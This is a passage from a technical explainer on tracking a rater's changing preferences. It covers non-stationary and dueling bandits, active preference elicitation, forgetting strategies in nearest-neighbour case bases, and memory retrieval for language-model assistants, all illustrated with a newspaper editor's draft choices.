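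A program's regret, the number of acceptances it misses by not making the best choice, depends on what counts as best. Say the editor accepts 80% of long drafts and 20% of short ones for 400 offers, then the reverse for another 400. A program that always offers long drafts gets 400 acceptances, as does one that always offers short drafts, so neither has any regret compared with the best single option. Dynamic regret compares the program with the best option in each round. Switching at the right moment would have gotten 640 acceptances, so each program's dynamic regret is 240. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) use a similar two-option example in *ANACONDA* to argue that a fixed benchmark means little once preferences change.

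No program can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may change without limit, so guarantees depend on how much they change. Researchers mainly use two measures:

- *The number of switches, S*, counts the rounds in which any preference probability differs from the round before.
- *Total variation, V*, takes the largest change in any probability from each round to the next and adds these up.

The first editor's reversal gives S = 1 and V = 0.6. If an editor's preference instead moves evenly by one point a week for 50 weeks, V is 0.5, but S is about 2,000 because the preference changes slightly with every comparison. Guarantees based on S therefore suit abrupt changes, and those based on V suit slow drift.

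### A bonus that grows as evidence ages

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) policies add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average reward and offer the option with the highest total. An option with little evidence gets a large bonus, so it can win a trial despite a poor average. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed a discounted version in 2006. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed it and added one with a sliding window. With rewards between 0 and 1, discounted UCB works as follows:

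1. The program discounts each past answer by γ, measuring its age in offers.
2. For each option i, it adds up the weights to get a discounted count N(i), and calculates the weighted average of the answers.
3. It adds the bonus 2√(ξ ln n / N(i)), where n is the sum of all the discounted counts and ξ is a constant that sets how much the program explores.
4. It offers the option with the highest total.

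While the program doesn't offer short drafts, their average stays the same, but every offer multiplies their count by γ. With γ at 49/51, the discount factor from the earlier examples, their bonus grows by 2% per offer and doubles in about 35 offers. Eventually short drafts have the highest total, and the program tries one again.

The effective sample size from the previous section measures how evenly the weights are spread, so it doesn't change when they all shrink by the same factor. It therefore can't replace the discounted count here.

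Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ offers. The bonus for option i is √(ξ ln τ / N(i)), where N(i) is the number of times i appears among those offers. The table shows a calculated example with τ = 50 and ξ = 1/2, the value of ξ in Garivier and Moulines's simulations. In this example, the editor has accepted 80% of the long drafts in the window and none of the short ones.

| Short drafts left in the window | Their bonus | Their total | Total for long drafts | Next offer |
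|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.01 | Long |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | Long |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Long |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 | Short |

If the editor accepts 20% of short drafts instead of none, this policy offers them about 6% of the time in the long run. Discounted UCB with γ = 49/51 has equally precise estimates but offers short drafts about 19% of the time, mainly because its formula doubles the bonus.

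Garivier and Moulines also derived settings for abrupt changes. For a year of 2,080 offers with two changes, their formulas give a window of 178 or a γ of 0.992. Both formulas require the number of changes in advance.

### Why rare trials miss a change

When rewards never change, the best policies have regret that grows only with the logarithm of T. They achieve this by trying inferior options less and less often, which is dangerous if an inferior option can improve. Garivier and Moulines proved how the two goals conflict. Let R be a policy's regret when rewards are fixed, and R* its average regret when an inferior option becomes the best one for a single period at a random time. Apart from extreme cases, in which the policy tries that option almost never or very often,

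R* ≥ C × T / R,

where C depends on the rewards but not on T. If R grows like log T, R* must grow at least as fast as T / log T, which is almost as bad as never adapting. No policy can keep both below the order of √T.

The proof divides the T rounds into equal periods. A policy that rarely tries the inferior option must hardly try it at all in some periods, and will miss a change that happens in one of them. The logarithm of 2,080 is about 8, and a program that offered short drafts eight times in a year would offer about two during a three-month change. Even if the rater accepted both, a long record of rejections would outweigh them.

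In one of their simulations, with three options and 10,000 rounds, the success rate of the third option rose from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. Plain UCB detected the rise quickly because it had tried that option so rarely that the bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the best option. Both forgetting versions adapted much faster.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies how old evidence delays such corrections. One policy it analyzes is ε-greedy, which offers the option with the best average except in a fixed share ε of rounds, when it picks at random. Suppose ε is 10% and the editor accepts half of all long drafts. In the first 1,040 offers, the program tries about 52 short drafts, and the editor rejects them all. If the editor then starts accepting every short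 draft, the average for short drafts reaches 50% only after 52 more trials, which take another 1,040 offers. A larger ε doesn't solve this, because it increases the rejections before the change in the same proportion as the acceptances after it. For any ε, a single well-timed change can cause a loss of at least T/8 over T rounds.

They prove that plain UCB can also lose a fixed share of all rewards after one change. Sliding-window UCB does better, but for every window length its worst-case regret with at most one change is at least

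(1/20) × the smaller of T and (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

A short window keeps discarding the evidence that separates two nearly equal options, and a long one keeps stale evidence. Other policies achieve regret of about √T on the same problems, so the weakness comes from using a window. This doesn't contradict Garivier and Moulines's better guarantee, which assumes the gap between options stays fixed as T grows. The bound is also small at the editor's scale. With two options and 2,080 offers, it amounts to about 20 lost acceptances a year.

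### A window for options described by features

Drafts differ in more than length, and a judgement about one draft carries information about others. In a linear bandit, each option has d features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights, θ, can change from round to round. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, measure the change by a variation budget B, an upper limit on the total distance that θ moves over T rounds. They bound the regret of a sliding-window UCB policy with a window of w rounds by a quantity of order

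wB + dT/√w,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term comes from stale judgements and the second from having too few. They are equal when

w = (dT/B)^(2/3).

With four features, 2,080 rounds and a B of 2, the formula gives a window of about 259. An eightfold increase in B cuts the window to a quarter of its length, as it did in the variance and bias calculation for a single preference. If B is unknown, Cheung and colleagues suggest either a window of (dT)^(2/3), or 411 here, or a bandit over bandits. The second method divides the rounds into blocks, treats each candidate window as an option, and learns from the rewards in each block which windows to use more often.

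The proof behind the window formula had a gap. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step underestimated the harm from stale judgements by a factor that grows with √(dw). *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) had identified the same missing factor. With the correction, the guaranteed regret grows like T^(3/4) × B^(1/4) instead of the T^(2/3) × B^(1/3) that Cheung and colleagues gave. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a program can match the corrected guarantee by erasing its data and starting again every d^(1/4) × √(T/B) rounds, which is every 46 rounds in the example above.

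In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that the original rate does hold if the options satisfy an orthogonal-direction condition. Drafts that differ in length, tone and quotations all at once probably don't meet it. For general options, Hu and colleagues recover the faster rate with a different method, which restarts at intervals and treats drift within each block as an error in the model. This method can only be used if the total drift is known in advance. All these formulas leave out constants, so 259 and 46 are more useful as evidence of how much the advice depends on the proof than as settings.

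### When the feedback is a comparison

A dueling bandit matches the editor's sessions more closely, because the program shows two options and learns only which one the rater prefers. An option's loss is the probability that the currently best option would beat it, minus 50%. Regret in a round is the average loss of the two options shown.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, run two copies of a bandit policy against each other. Each copy picks one option of the pair and earns a reward when its option wins. Both keep a minimum probability of trying every option. After each round, they also give every option a small share of the total weight, so that an option with a long losing record can recover. Without logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

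√(SKT) for S switches, and V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for total variation V.

Saha and Gupta prove that no policy can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. The program can reach the first rate only if it has the value of S when it sets its learning rate. Otherwise the guarantee weakens to S√(KT), which is twice as large when there are four switches.

S can also be pessimistic. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options where the first always wins and the other two trade places every round. S is then about T, even though the best option never changes. Their algorithm depends only on the number of times the best option changes, and it doesn't need that number as an input. It drops options that lose too often, then brings all of them back for scheduled replays of random length. If a dropped option has improved, a replay reveals it.

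Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, use a count that ignores still more changes. An option has significant regret if, over some stretch of n rounds, its total loss against the best option reaches √(Kn), where K is the number of options. A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret since the last shift, so that no safe choice remains. With two options and a loss of 30 points per round, an option reaches the limit after about 22 rounds. The first editor's reversal therefore counts as one significant shift, but a lapse of a few comparisons doesn't count.

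If the rater's preferences always meet two conditions, a program can track significant shifts without knowing how many there are. Its regret is then of order √(KLT) for L shifts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose the rater ranks a above b and b above c, and define the margin between two options as the probability that the rater prefers the higher-ranked one, minus 50%.

- *Strong stochastic transitivity.* The margin of a over c is at least as large as each of the other two margins.
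- *Stochastic triangle inequality.* The margin of a over c is no larger than the other two margins added together.

The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions. For example, if the odds are 2 to 1 for a over b and 3 to 1 for b over c, the margins above 50% are 17 and 25 points, and the margin for a over c is 36 points.

If either condition can fail, no algorithm can give this guarantee, even if each round has an option that beats all the others. Suk and Agarwal's counterexample has three options and no significant shifts. In each round, the first option is randomly set either to always beat the third or to always lose to it, while the second is nearly tied with both. The second option is safe throughout, but the program can't identify it because every comparison comes out 50:50 on average. The program's regret is at least T/8 in the worst case. A real editor is unlikely to reverse at random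 from one comparison to the next, so the result matters more for general guarantees than for this rater.

A larger obstacle for one rater is the amount of data these methods need. Kleine Buening and Saha's rule for dropping an option includes an unspecified constant. Even with that constant set to 1, if the editor chose the longer draft 80% of the time, the rule wouldn't be expected to drop short drafts within a year of 2,080 comparisons. MASTER is a leading general method that needs no advance knowledge of the drift. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved that MASTER's tests for change can't trigger with fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, or about 600,000 years of the editor's sessions.

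### What a labelling session changes

Regret counts every poor offer. That suits the summaries the program chooses by itself during the week, since readers see the bad ones. In a labelling session, a bad draft takes the editor only a little time to read, and the comparison is meant to improve later choices. Dueling regret even rewards an uninformative comparison, since it reaches zero when the program pairs the best option with itself.

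Active learning, the study of which examples to label, fits a session better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, requests labels in batches of 50 and evaluates each method by how accurately the resulting reward model predicts other comparisons. But its labels were fixed in advance, so the experiment can't show what happens when a rater's preferences change.

A common method is uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) adapts it to changing data with a fixed labelling budget. Its serious weakness under drift is that it can miss changes in cases where the model's prediction is confident. The version in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) selects only cases with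 a predicted probability between 30% and 70%. The first editor's model gives the longer draft 80%, so this rule would never select a question about length again, however old the evidence. That paper also includes random sampling as a baseline, on the hypothesis that it can detect a change in any region.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared actively chosen questions with random ones, using simulated raters who changed their preferences once within 50 comparisons. With five features, a Bayesian method that picked the most informative question overtook random questions within 20 comparisons of a complete change. With ten features, the two active methods tested did no better than random questions after such a change, and sometimes did worse. The simulated learner gave old answers full weight, which probably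 slowed its recovery. Still, questions that seem informative under an outdated model can be poor ones, so some of the editor's questions should be random.

### A weekly rule for the editor

A reasonable starting point is to use 8 of the 40 comparisons to repeat old questions, which is about the share that discounted UCB gave to short drafts in the example above. Four of these go to the questions with the least recent evidence, and the other four are chosen at random. This split is based on calculation rather than tests with raters.

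1. The program sorts the archive into a few kinds of question, such as length in the phone edition or factual errors.
2. For each kind, it adds up the discounted weights of the judgements.
3. It picks four old pairs at random from the kind with the lowest total, leaving out any the editor saw in the past two weeks.
4. It draws four more pairs at random from the whole archive, again leaving out recent ones.

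The table applies the second step with an illustrative half-life of ten weeks. To keep the arithmetic simple, all judgements of one kind have the same age. The last column is 0.5/√N, where N is the discounted count.

| Kind of question | Judgements | Age in weeks | Discounted count | Uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, phone edition | 120 | 2 | 104 | 5 |
| Factual errors | 100 | 10 | 50 | 7 |
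| Length, weekend paper | 60 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Number of quotations | 40 | 30 | 5 | 22 |

The four targeted questions are about quotations for three weeks, and then about the weekend paper. Uncertainty here means a lack of recent evidence, whichever way the answers went. An editor who splits 50:50 on quotations in 100 recent comparisons is probably indifferent, so the program has little reason to ask again. It has more reason to ask if the editor's answers were nearly all the same but are a year old, since the preference may have changed.

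Four questions are enough to notice a large change. Suppose the model predicts with 80% confidence that the editor will pick the longer draft in each, and the program issues a warning if the editor picks the shorter one at least three times. If the editor's preferences haven't changed, the program issues a warning in 2.7% of sessions, or once or twice a year. If they have completely reversed, like the first editor's, it issues one in 82% of sessions. If the chance of picking the longer draft has only dropped from 80% to 60%, it issues one in 18%, so detecting smaller changes takes several rounds of questions.

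A warning can trigger the drift test described earlier, which uses 25 old pairs. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes a schedule that raises the labelling rate when a detector signals drift, then cuts it below normal for a while before restoring it. For the editor, that could mean 25 old questions in the week after the warning, four a week for the next month, and then eight a week again.

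## Forgetting in a case base

If the 25 repeated pairs confirm that the editor now prefers shorter drafts, a program with a case base can reweight its stored judgements before its next decision. The obvious way is to weight each judgement by how similar it is to the new pair and how old it is.

### Weighting votes by similarity and age

Let s be the similarity between a stored case and the query, the new pair that needs a decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a be the case's age, counted in later judgements. The case's vote then has the weight

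w = s × γ^a.

The estimated probability that the editor will pick the longer draft is that draft's share of the total weight. Suppose γ = 49/51, as in the earlier examples, and three cases are retrieved. Two have a similarity of 0.9, are 60 judgements old and favour the longer draft. The third has a similarity of 0.6, is five judgements old and favours the shorter one. By similarity alone, the longer draft has 75% of the weight. With the discount, the two old cases keep only 9% of their weight, and the longer draft's share falls to 25%.

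That γ suits a single preference that every comparison tests. In a case base, only the judgements near the query are useful, and there may be few of them. *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (Barros, Santos and Barddal, 2022) describes the simplest kind of forgetting, a fixed-length queue in which each new case replaces the oldest. If one judgement in ten falls near the query, a queue of 50 holds about five usable cases. The standard error of their vote is about 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for a vote of all 50.

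A queue that keeps only the latest comparisons can lose every case on a rare topic. If one comparison in a hundred concerns an obituary, a queue of 50 will contain no obituaries about 61% of the time, even if the editor's view of obituaries hasn't changed. The program gets no warning of the gap, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns k cases. It returns the nearest ones left, perhaps profiles of politicians, and counts their votes.

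Discounting keeps the old obituaries in the store but can leave them with almost no influence. If the program ranks cases by w, an obituary with a similarity of 0.9 from 100 judgements ago scores 0.016. An unrelated football report with a similarity of 0.3 from five judgements ago scores 0.25, so football reports fill the list of neighbours. Searching by similarity first and applying γ afterwards prevents this. Even then, an obituary has 55 times the weight of one from 100 judgements earlier, which gives the topic an effective sample size of 1.04. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the latest obituary, and if the editor gives the less usual answer 20% of the time, that judgement will be misleading in one case out of five.

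Selecting cases partly by age can also make results worse when nothing is changing. *A Concept Drift-Tolerant Case-base Editing Technique* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) tested FISH2, which selects cases by the sum of their distances in time and content. On five sets of 1,000 emails treated as free of drift, FISH2 filtered spam significantly worse than the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to FISH2 penalising old cases whether or not anything has changed.

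### Fading only where new cases arrive

*Explicit Forgetting Algorithms for Memory Based Learning* (Salganicoff, 1993) compares three ways to forget. The first, time-weighted forgetting (later called "time-windowed"), multiplies every case's weight by γ each time a new case arrives and deletes any case whose weight falls below a threshold. With γ at 49/51 and a threshold of 0.1, it deletes each case after 58 further judgements. The method therefore keeps a window of recent cases and gives older ones less weight, but like a queue, it leaves rare topics with no cases.

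Locally weighted forgetting ages a case only when a new one arrives nearby:

1. The program stores the new case with a weight of 1.
2. It finds the m stored cases nearest to the new one.
3. It multiplies the weight of each by a factor below 1, which is smaller the closer that case is to the new one.
4. It deletes any case whose weight has fallen below the threshold.

Under local forgetting, a stored obituary keeps its full weight until another obituary, or something similar, comes in. In Salganicoff's simulations, local forgetting did better than time-weighted forgetting when both the mix of questions and the correct answers changed, and equally well when only the answers changed.

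A simple version for the editor keeps the formula for w but defines a case's age as the number of later judgements near it. With a local discount factor of 5/6, the effective sample size approaches 11 in every topic that comes up often enough. A topic with only four judgements, however old, has an effective sample size of 3.8.

A local window applies the same idea by taking a majority vote among the eleven most recent judgements near the query. When the first editor's preference reverses at session 11, all eleven predate the change. If every answer followed the editor's main preference, the program would switch once six of them had been replaced by newer ones. With one comparison in ten near the query, each session of 40 comparisons adds four judgements to the window, so the switch would take a session and a half.

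The editor's answers are noisy, so the switch is more gradual. The table gives the calculated chance that the vote picks the shorter draft, assuming the editor chose it 20% of the time before the change and 80% afterwards.

| Sessions since the change | Votes from after the change | Chance that the vote picks the shorter draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 11 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 of 11 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 6 of 11 | 60% |
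| 2 | 8 of 11 | 87% |
| 3 | 11 of 11 | 99% |

A global window of 50 would switch sooner, because it needs only three new votes out of five, which arrive in three quarters of a session. But even once the window holds only new judgements, a vote of five picks the longer draft 6% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote of eleven.

On rare topics, local forgetting keeps stale cases for too long, which is the opposite of a global window's fault. At one obituary per hundred comparisons, six new ones take 15 weeks to arrive. If the editor's reason for wanting short drafts also applies to obituaries, the program will keep recommending long ones for most of that time. Using the previous section's four targeted questions a week to ask about obituaries shortens the wait to a week and a half.

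Local forgetting weakens old cases even when new ones agree with them. If the editor's taste in match reports never changes, each new match report still weakens the earlier ones, and the program loses correct evidence.

### Keeping a record of each case's accuracy

A program can avoid that loss by checking whether a stored case still predicts the rater's answers. Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, did this with an algorithm called IB3. They designed it for noise rather than drift:

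1. The program predicts each new answer and stores the new case only if the prediction was wrong.
2. It notes which of the stored cases near the new one had the right answer, and so builds up a record for each.
3. It compares a case's accuracy with the overall frequency of that case's answer, using a confidence interval for each figure.
4. If the accuracy is clearly higher, at 90% confidence, the case may vote. If it is clearly lower, at 75% confidence, the program deletes the case. Otherwise, the case stays in the store and waits.

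On a set of Hungarian heart disease records, IB3 reached 80.5% accuracy while storing 7.5% of the cases, whereas storing every case gave 58.7%. Although heart disease is unrelated to taste, the result shows how much noisy cases can harm a nearest-neighbour vote.

IB3 is a poor fit for a rater whose preferences change, for two reasons. First, it gives a case a vote only if the case is right more often than its answer occurs overall. If the editor picks the longer draft 80% of the time on every topic, a case that favours longer drafts is also right 80% of the time, so it should never earn a vote. Second, it judges a case on its whole record. Suppose a case has been right in 40 of its 50 predictions when the editor's preference reverses. From then on it is right one time in five, and its overall accuracy takes another 50 predictions to fall to 50%. At four near judgements a session, that is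 more than twelve weeks.

Salganicoff's third method, prediction-error context switching (PECS), solves both problems. *Tolerating Concept and Sampling Shift in Lazy Learning* (Salganicoff, 1997) describes a program that stores every new case and lets it vote at once. For each case, the program keeps only the results of the last few predictions and compares their accuracy with a fixed threshold. A case that does badly becomes inactive and loses its vote, but the program keeps updating its record and can reactivate it later.

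Lu and colleagues ran PECS on the last ten predictions, with an 80% confidence interval and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, a case becomes inactive once it has been wrong in eight of its last ten predictions, and returns once it has been right in eight of them. After the editor's reversal, a typical old vote for the longer draft becomes inactive after about ten near judgements, or two and a half sessions.

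In the 1993 simulation, the correct answers switched back and forth between two rules. A nearest-neighbour program that kept every case couldn't follow the switches, but the error-based method followed them about as well as local forgetting did. When the rule stopped changing, the error-based method's error rate fell towards that of the program that kept every case, whereas local forgetting's error rate levelled off at a higher value. The 1997 paper reports that PECS had the best overall accuracy across several kinds of simulated change.

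Each question in these simulations had a correct answer, but questions about a rater's preferences often don't. Suppose an editor steadily picks the longer draft 80% of the time. A stored case favouring the shorter draft agrees with only one later answer in five, so PECS will eventually deactivate it and almost never reactivate it. Nearly all the active cases will then favour the longer draft, and the program will estimate a probability close to 100% instead of 80%. It will still predict the draft the editor is more likely to pick. But a program that uses the vote as a probability, for example to decide when to ask the editor, should count the inactive cases too.

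### A short-term and a long-term memory

Another solution is to keep two stores. Losing, Hammer and Wersing, in *KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift*, introduced this method, SAM-kNN, in 2016. The short-term memory is a window of recent cases, and the long-term memory holds older cases that don't contradict them. For each new judgement, the program does the following:

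1. It adds the case to the short-term memory.
2. It considers cutting the window to a half, a quarter and so on, but never below 50 cases. For each length, it predicts every case in the window from the earlier ones, and it keeps the length with the fewest errors.
3. If the window shrinks, it moves the cases it cut to the long-term memory, except those that contradict the remaining window.
4. It removes long-term cases that contradict the new judgement. To decide how far to look, it finds the five nearest short-term cases and takes the distance to the farthest one with the same answer as the new case. Among the five nearest long-term cases, it deletes any within that distance that have the opposite answer.
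5. It keeps score of three voters, namely the short-term memory, the long-term memory and both combined. The one with the best recent accuracy makes the next prediction.

If the two memories together exceed 5,000 cases, the program compresses the long-term memory. A single editor would take more than two years to produce that many cases.

If the window still held all 480 judgements after session 12, the program would compare window lengths of 480, 240, 120 and 60. Only the 60-judgement window excludes everything from before the change, so it should have the fewest errors. The program would then clean the other 420 judgements and move the remaining ones to long-term memory. Old judgements about factual errors would survive, because nothing recent contradicts them, and so would old judgements about obituaries. Cleaning would remove most old votes for longer drafts wherever the editor had recently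 chosen shorter ones.

SAM-kNN therefore keeps cases about a topic that goes away and comes back, but not answers that the editor has reversed. If an editor wants shorter drafts only during elections, the judgements made during elections would erase part of the record from other times, and vice versa. SAM-kNN also uses whichever memory has the best recent score for every question. When that is the short-term memory, it is used even for questions about obituaries, whether or not it contains any.

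Noise also triggers deletions. Suppose the editor's preference for longer drafts stays at 80%, and one odd answer favours the shorter draft. There is a 67% chance that at least one of its five nearest short-term neighbours is also an odd answer. The program may then delete several good long-term judgements because of one odd answer. *Drift-Aware Multi-Memory Model for Imbalanced Data Streams* (2020) found a related effect on weather records. SAM-kNN removed more cases of the less common outcome than that paper's own method did, and the common outcome took up a growing share of SAM-kNN's long-term memory.

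### Telling noise from drift inside the store

An answer that contradicts those in similar cases may be a mistake or the first sign of a new preference. Deleting every such case keeps mistakes out of the case base but prevents the program from learning the new preference, while keeping them all lets mistakes accumulate.

Spam filtering was an early practical test because people's email changes constantly and every message gets a label. In 2005, Delany and colleagues built a filter that periodically edited its case base in two passes. The first, blame-based noise removal, deleted a case if it had contributed to an error and every case it helped to classify would still be classified correctly without it. The second removed redundant cases. The filter also occasionally selected new features and rebuilt the whole case base. Lu and colleagues report that it outperformed both an unmaintained case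 base and one that used a window. Each of its two streams contained more than 10,000 emails from about a year, and the edited case bases ended up with 1,512 and 2,518 cases.

Lu and colleagues had three objections to the editing method. Its designers had developed both passes for data that don't change, so it could keep discarding the first examples of a new pattern as noise, especially when the change was gradual. It could also fail to remove groups of outdated cases. Two outdated cases that lie close together classify each other correctly, so each appears useful and the method keeps both, even while they cause errors nearby. Finally, the blame rule didn't update its record of which cases help classify which others, so it could keep a noisy case because that case had helped classify one it had already deleted.

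Their own method first looks for drift. It compares the cases in two recent windows and marks the regions of the store where the distribution has changed most. Then it runs what they call noise-enhanced fast context switching:

1. When a new case arrives outside the marked regions, the program applies the blame rule and deletes the case if it looks like noise. Inside a marked region, it keeps the case, because it may represent a new preference.
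2. If it keeps the case, it applies the blame rule to the older cases that conflict with it. It spares recent cases in the marked regions, since the new one could still be a slip.
3. It updates the last ten results of each nearby case, and deactivates or reactivates cases as PECS does. This catches the groups of stale cases that the blame rule misses.
4. It updates its record of which cases help to classify which others.

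The program would probably treat an odd vote by the editor for a shorter draft in session 9 as noise. It would keep the same vote in session 12 if it had marked phone-edition length as a region of change. Finding that region is harder with one rater, because the editor produces only about 170 comparisons in 30 days, while each 30-day window in the spam experiments typically held several hundred emails. The repeated pairs from the drift test could mark the region instead, since the method accepts any drift detector. If a detector can't locate the change, the program has to keep every new case while the alarm lasts.

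When the store grows past a size limit, a second algorithm, stepwise redundancy removal, thins it out evenly:

1. The program starts with the cases that the most other cases could replace, which usually lie deep inside a group.
2. It deletes a case only if the rest of the store can still classify that case correctly, along with every earlier deletion that depended on it.
3. It then locks the nearest cases that make this possible, two of them in a vote of three, so that it can't delete them in the same round.
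4. If it can't delete a case safely, it keeps that case for good. It repeats the rounds until the store is small enough or nothing more can go.

Locking prevents the program from removing all the cases in one region before it removes any from the others. Many older methods keep only the cases on the border between two answers. Lu and colleagues think this removes too many cases when preferences drift, because a border that moves may leave a region with no cases.

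The combined results were good on spam and modest elsewhere. On the two year-long streams, context switching passed a significantly higher share of truly legitimate messages, among all those it passed as legitimate, than PECS, IB3 or storing every case. With limits of 1,500 and 2,500 cases, the full method also beat Salganicoff's time-weighted forgetting. Its advantage over Delany's editing was significant only at the 90% level.

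On 50 years of daily weather data from an air force base in Nebraska, context switching predicted rain correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for PECS and 72.1% for a store that kept every case. None of those differences was significant. An ensemble of several classifiers did best, at 75.9%.

In the simulated streams, the full method's accuracy fell more sharply immediately after each sudden change than that of FISH2 or Delany's editing, probably because it treats the first new answers as noise until it detects the change. It then recovered faster and finished with the best overall accuracy, though its lead over those two was not significant. Removing redundant cases also lowered accuracy. On 14 ordinary data sets without drift, keeping 41% of the cases reduced average accuracy from 74.1% to 71.5%. One editor's archive is small enough to search in full, so a personal system has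 little reason to remove redundant cases.

### Changing the vote and leaving the store alone

Every method so far that judges cases by their accuracy or consistency also deletes or deactivates some of them, and a mistaken deletion can't be undone. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek, October 2026) questions whether this editing is necessary. Its method, PAI-KNN, keeps a plain queue of 1,024 cases and adapts only when it makes a prediction.

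It first estimates how common each answer is at present, over a window that it chooses by doubling from 64 answers, much as Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does. It then gives answer i the score

(nᵢ / Nᵢ) × (θNᵢ/N + (1 − θ)/m).

Here nᵢ is the number of neighbours with answer i, Nᵢ is the number of times that answer occurs in the chosen window of N cases, and m is the number of possible answers. Setting θ to 1 gives the ordinary vote, and setting it to 0 fully corrects for how common each answer is. For example, with θ at 0, if 6 of 20 neighbours have an answer that makes up 10% of recent cases and the other 14 have the answer that makes up the remaining 90%, the rarer answer wins because 6/0.1 is larger than 14/0.9.

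Callies and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 200,000 cases. In one stream, the common and rare answers swapped twice. On a measure that weights both answers equally, SAM-kNN's score fell faster than that of an ordinary vote from a plain queue, while PAI-KNN's stayed high throughout. But PAI-KNN had lower overall accuracy, and it generally did worse than its competitors on streams that didn't change. SAM-kNN did very well where many cases lay in rare locations, which suggests that its long-term memory helps when there is little information about rare topics.

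The formula itself works poorly for modelling a rater. If the editor picks the longer draft 80% of the time and 12 of 20 neighbours favour it, full correction gives it a score proportional to 12/0.8 = 15, against 8/0.2 = 40 for the shorter draft. The program would then choose the shorter draft, which the editor probably doesn't want. The imbalance being corrected is the editor's preference, so a personal system should keep θ at or near 1. The more useful idea is to adjust the vote and leave the records unchanged, because the program can reverse a bad adjustment at the next query.

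### When an old taste returns

The choice between deleting, down-weighting and archiving matters most when a rater returns to an earlier preference. Suppose the first editor wants shorter drafts from session 11 to session 30, and longer ones again from session 31. For the phone edition, the archive then holds 40 near judgements from before session 11 and 80 from sessions 11 to 30.

| Method | Old judgements at session 31 | Consequence |
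|---|---|---|
| Deleting | None | The program relearns the preference topic by topic and can't correct a false alarm |
| Down-weighting, local factor 5/6 | All 40, with less than a millionth of the total weight | Relearning takes as long as after deletion, but the program can still restore the weights |
| Archiving at zero weight | All 40, inactive | The program can restore them at once if it notices that the old preference is back |

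PECS restores cases one at a time, which is too slow to help with a common question. It restores an old vote for the longer draft only after eight of that case's last ten predictions are correct, which takes about ten judgements on nearby cases. By then, a majority vote of the eleven most recent cases has usually switched, because that takes only about six judgements.

Archiving saves time when the program can restore a whole period together. If the editor prefers the longer draft in four comparisons out of five, the odds that the old preference is back increase 64-fold, as in the earlier calculation for stored preferences. Five questions about common topics could reactivate all 400 judgements from the first ten sessions, including those on obituaries, which would otherwise take 15 weeks to relearn. The program should first check that the judgements it restores agree with the newest answers,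 because the editor may have returned to longer drafts but kept a stricter standard for quotations.

To restore the judgements from an earlier period, the program must have stored the date of each one and any context that might explain the preference, such as the edition or an election campaign. If the context predicts the preference, the program can include it in the similarity measure. It will then retrieve this year's election stories when next year's arrive, without waiting for a drift alarm.

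## When a language model reads the stored judgements

Many AI assistants keep a case base but replace the neighbours' vote with a language model. The program still searches the archive for records that resemble the new question, but then copies them into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks which draft the editor would choose. The records can include the editor's remarks, which a vote cannot use, as well as the choices. If the editor once wrote "too long for a phone screen" next to a rejected draft, the model can apply that reason to an article unlike any in the archive.

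This flexibility makes old judgements harder to discount. When stored records vote, a program can multiply an old record's weight by 0.1 and calculate the effect on the result. When a language model reads the records in a prompt, the program can omit an old one or add its date or a comment, but it can't calculate how much a record it keeps will influence the model.

### Why similarity finds outdated judgements

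Similarity search doesn't separate old preferences from new ones, because both concern the same topic. "I like full summaries" and "I like short summaries" are about equally close to a question about summary length. After session 12, five sixths of the first editor's records predate the change. If the program retrieves ten of them without regard to date, there is a 16% chance that all ten are outdated, and the prompt then contains no evidence that the editor's preference has changed.

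Adding dates helps only if the recent records are reliable. The editor still picks the longer draft 20% of the time, so if the prompt contains two recent records, there is a 36% chance that at least one is misleading.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* that similarity measures whether a record shares the question's topic, but the program needs records that help to answer the question.

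The most useful record may not share the question's topic. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a similarity search finds her old remarks about Socratic discussion. It is unlikely to find the conversation about her new job, which is the only sign that those remarks are out of date.

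### Tests with a known change of preference

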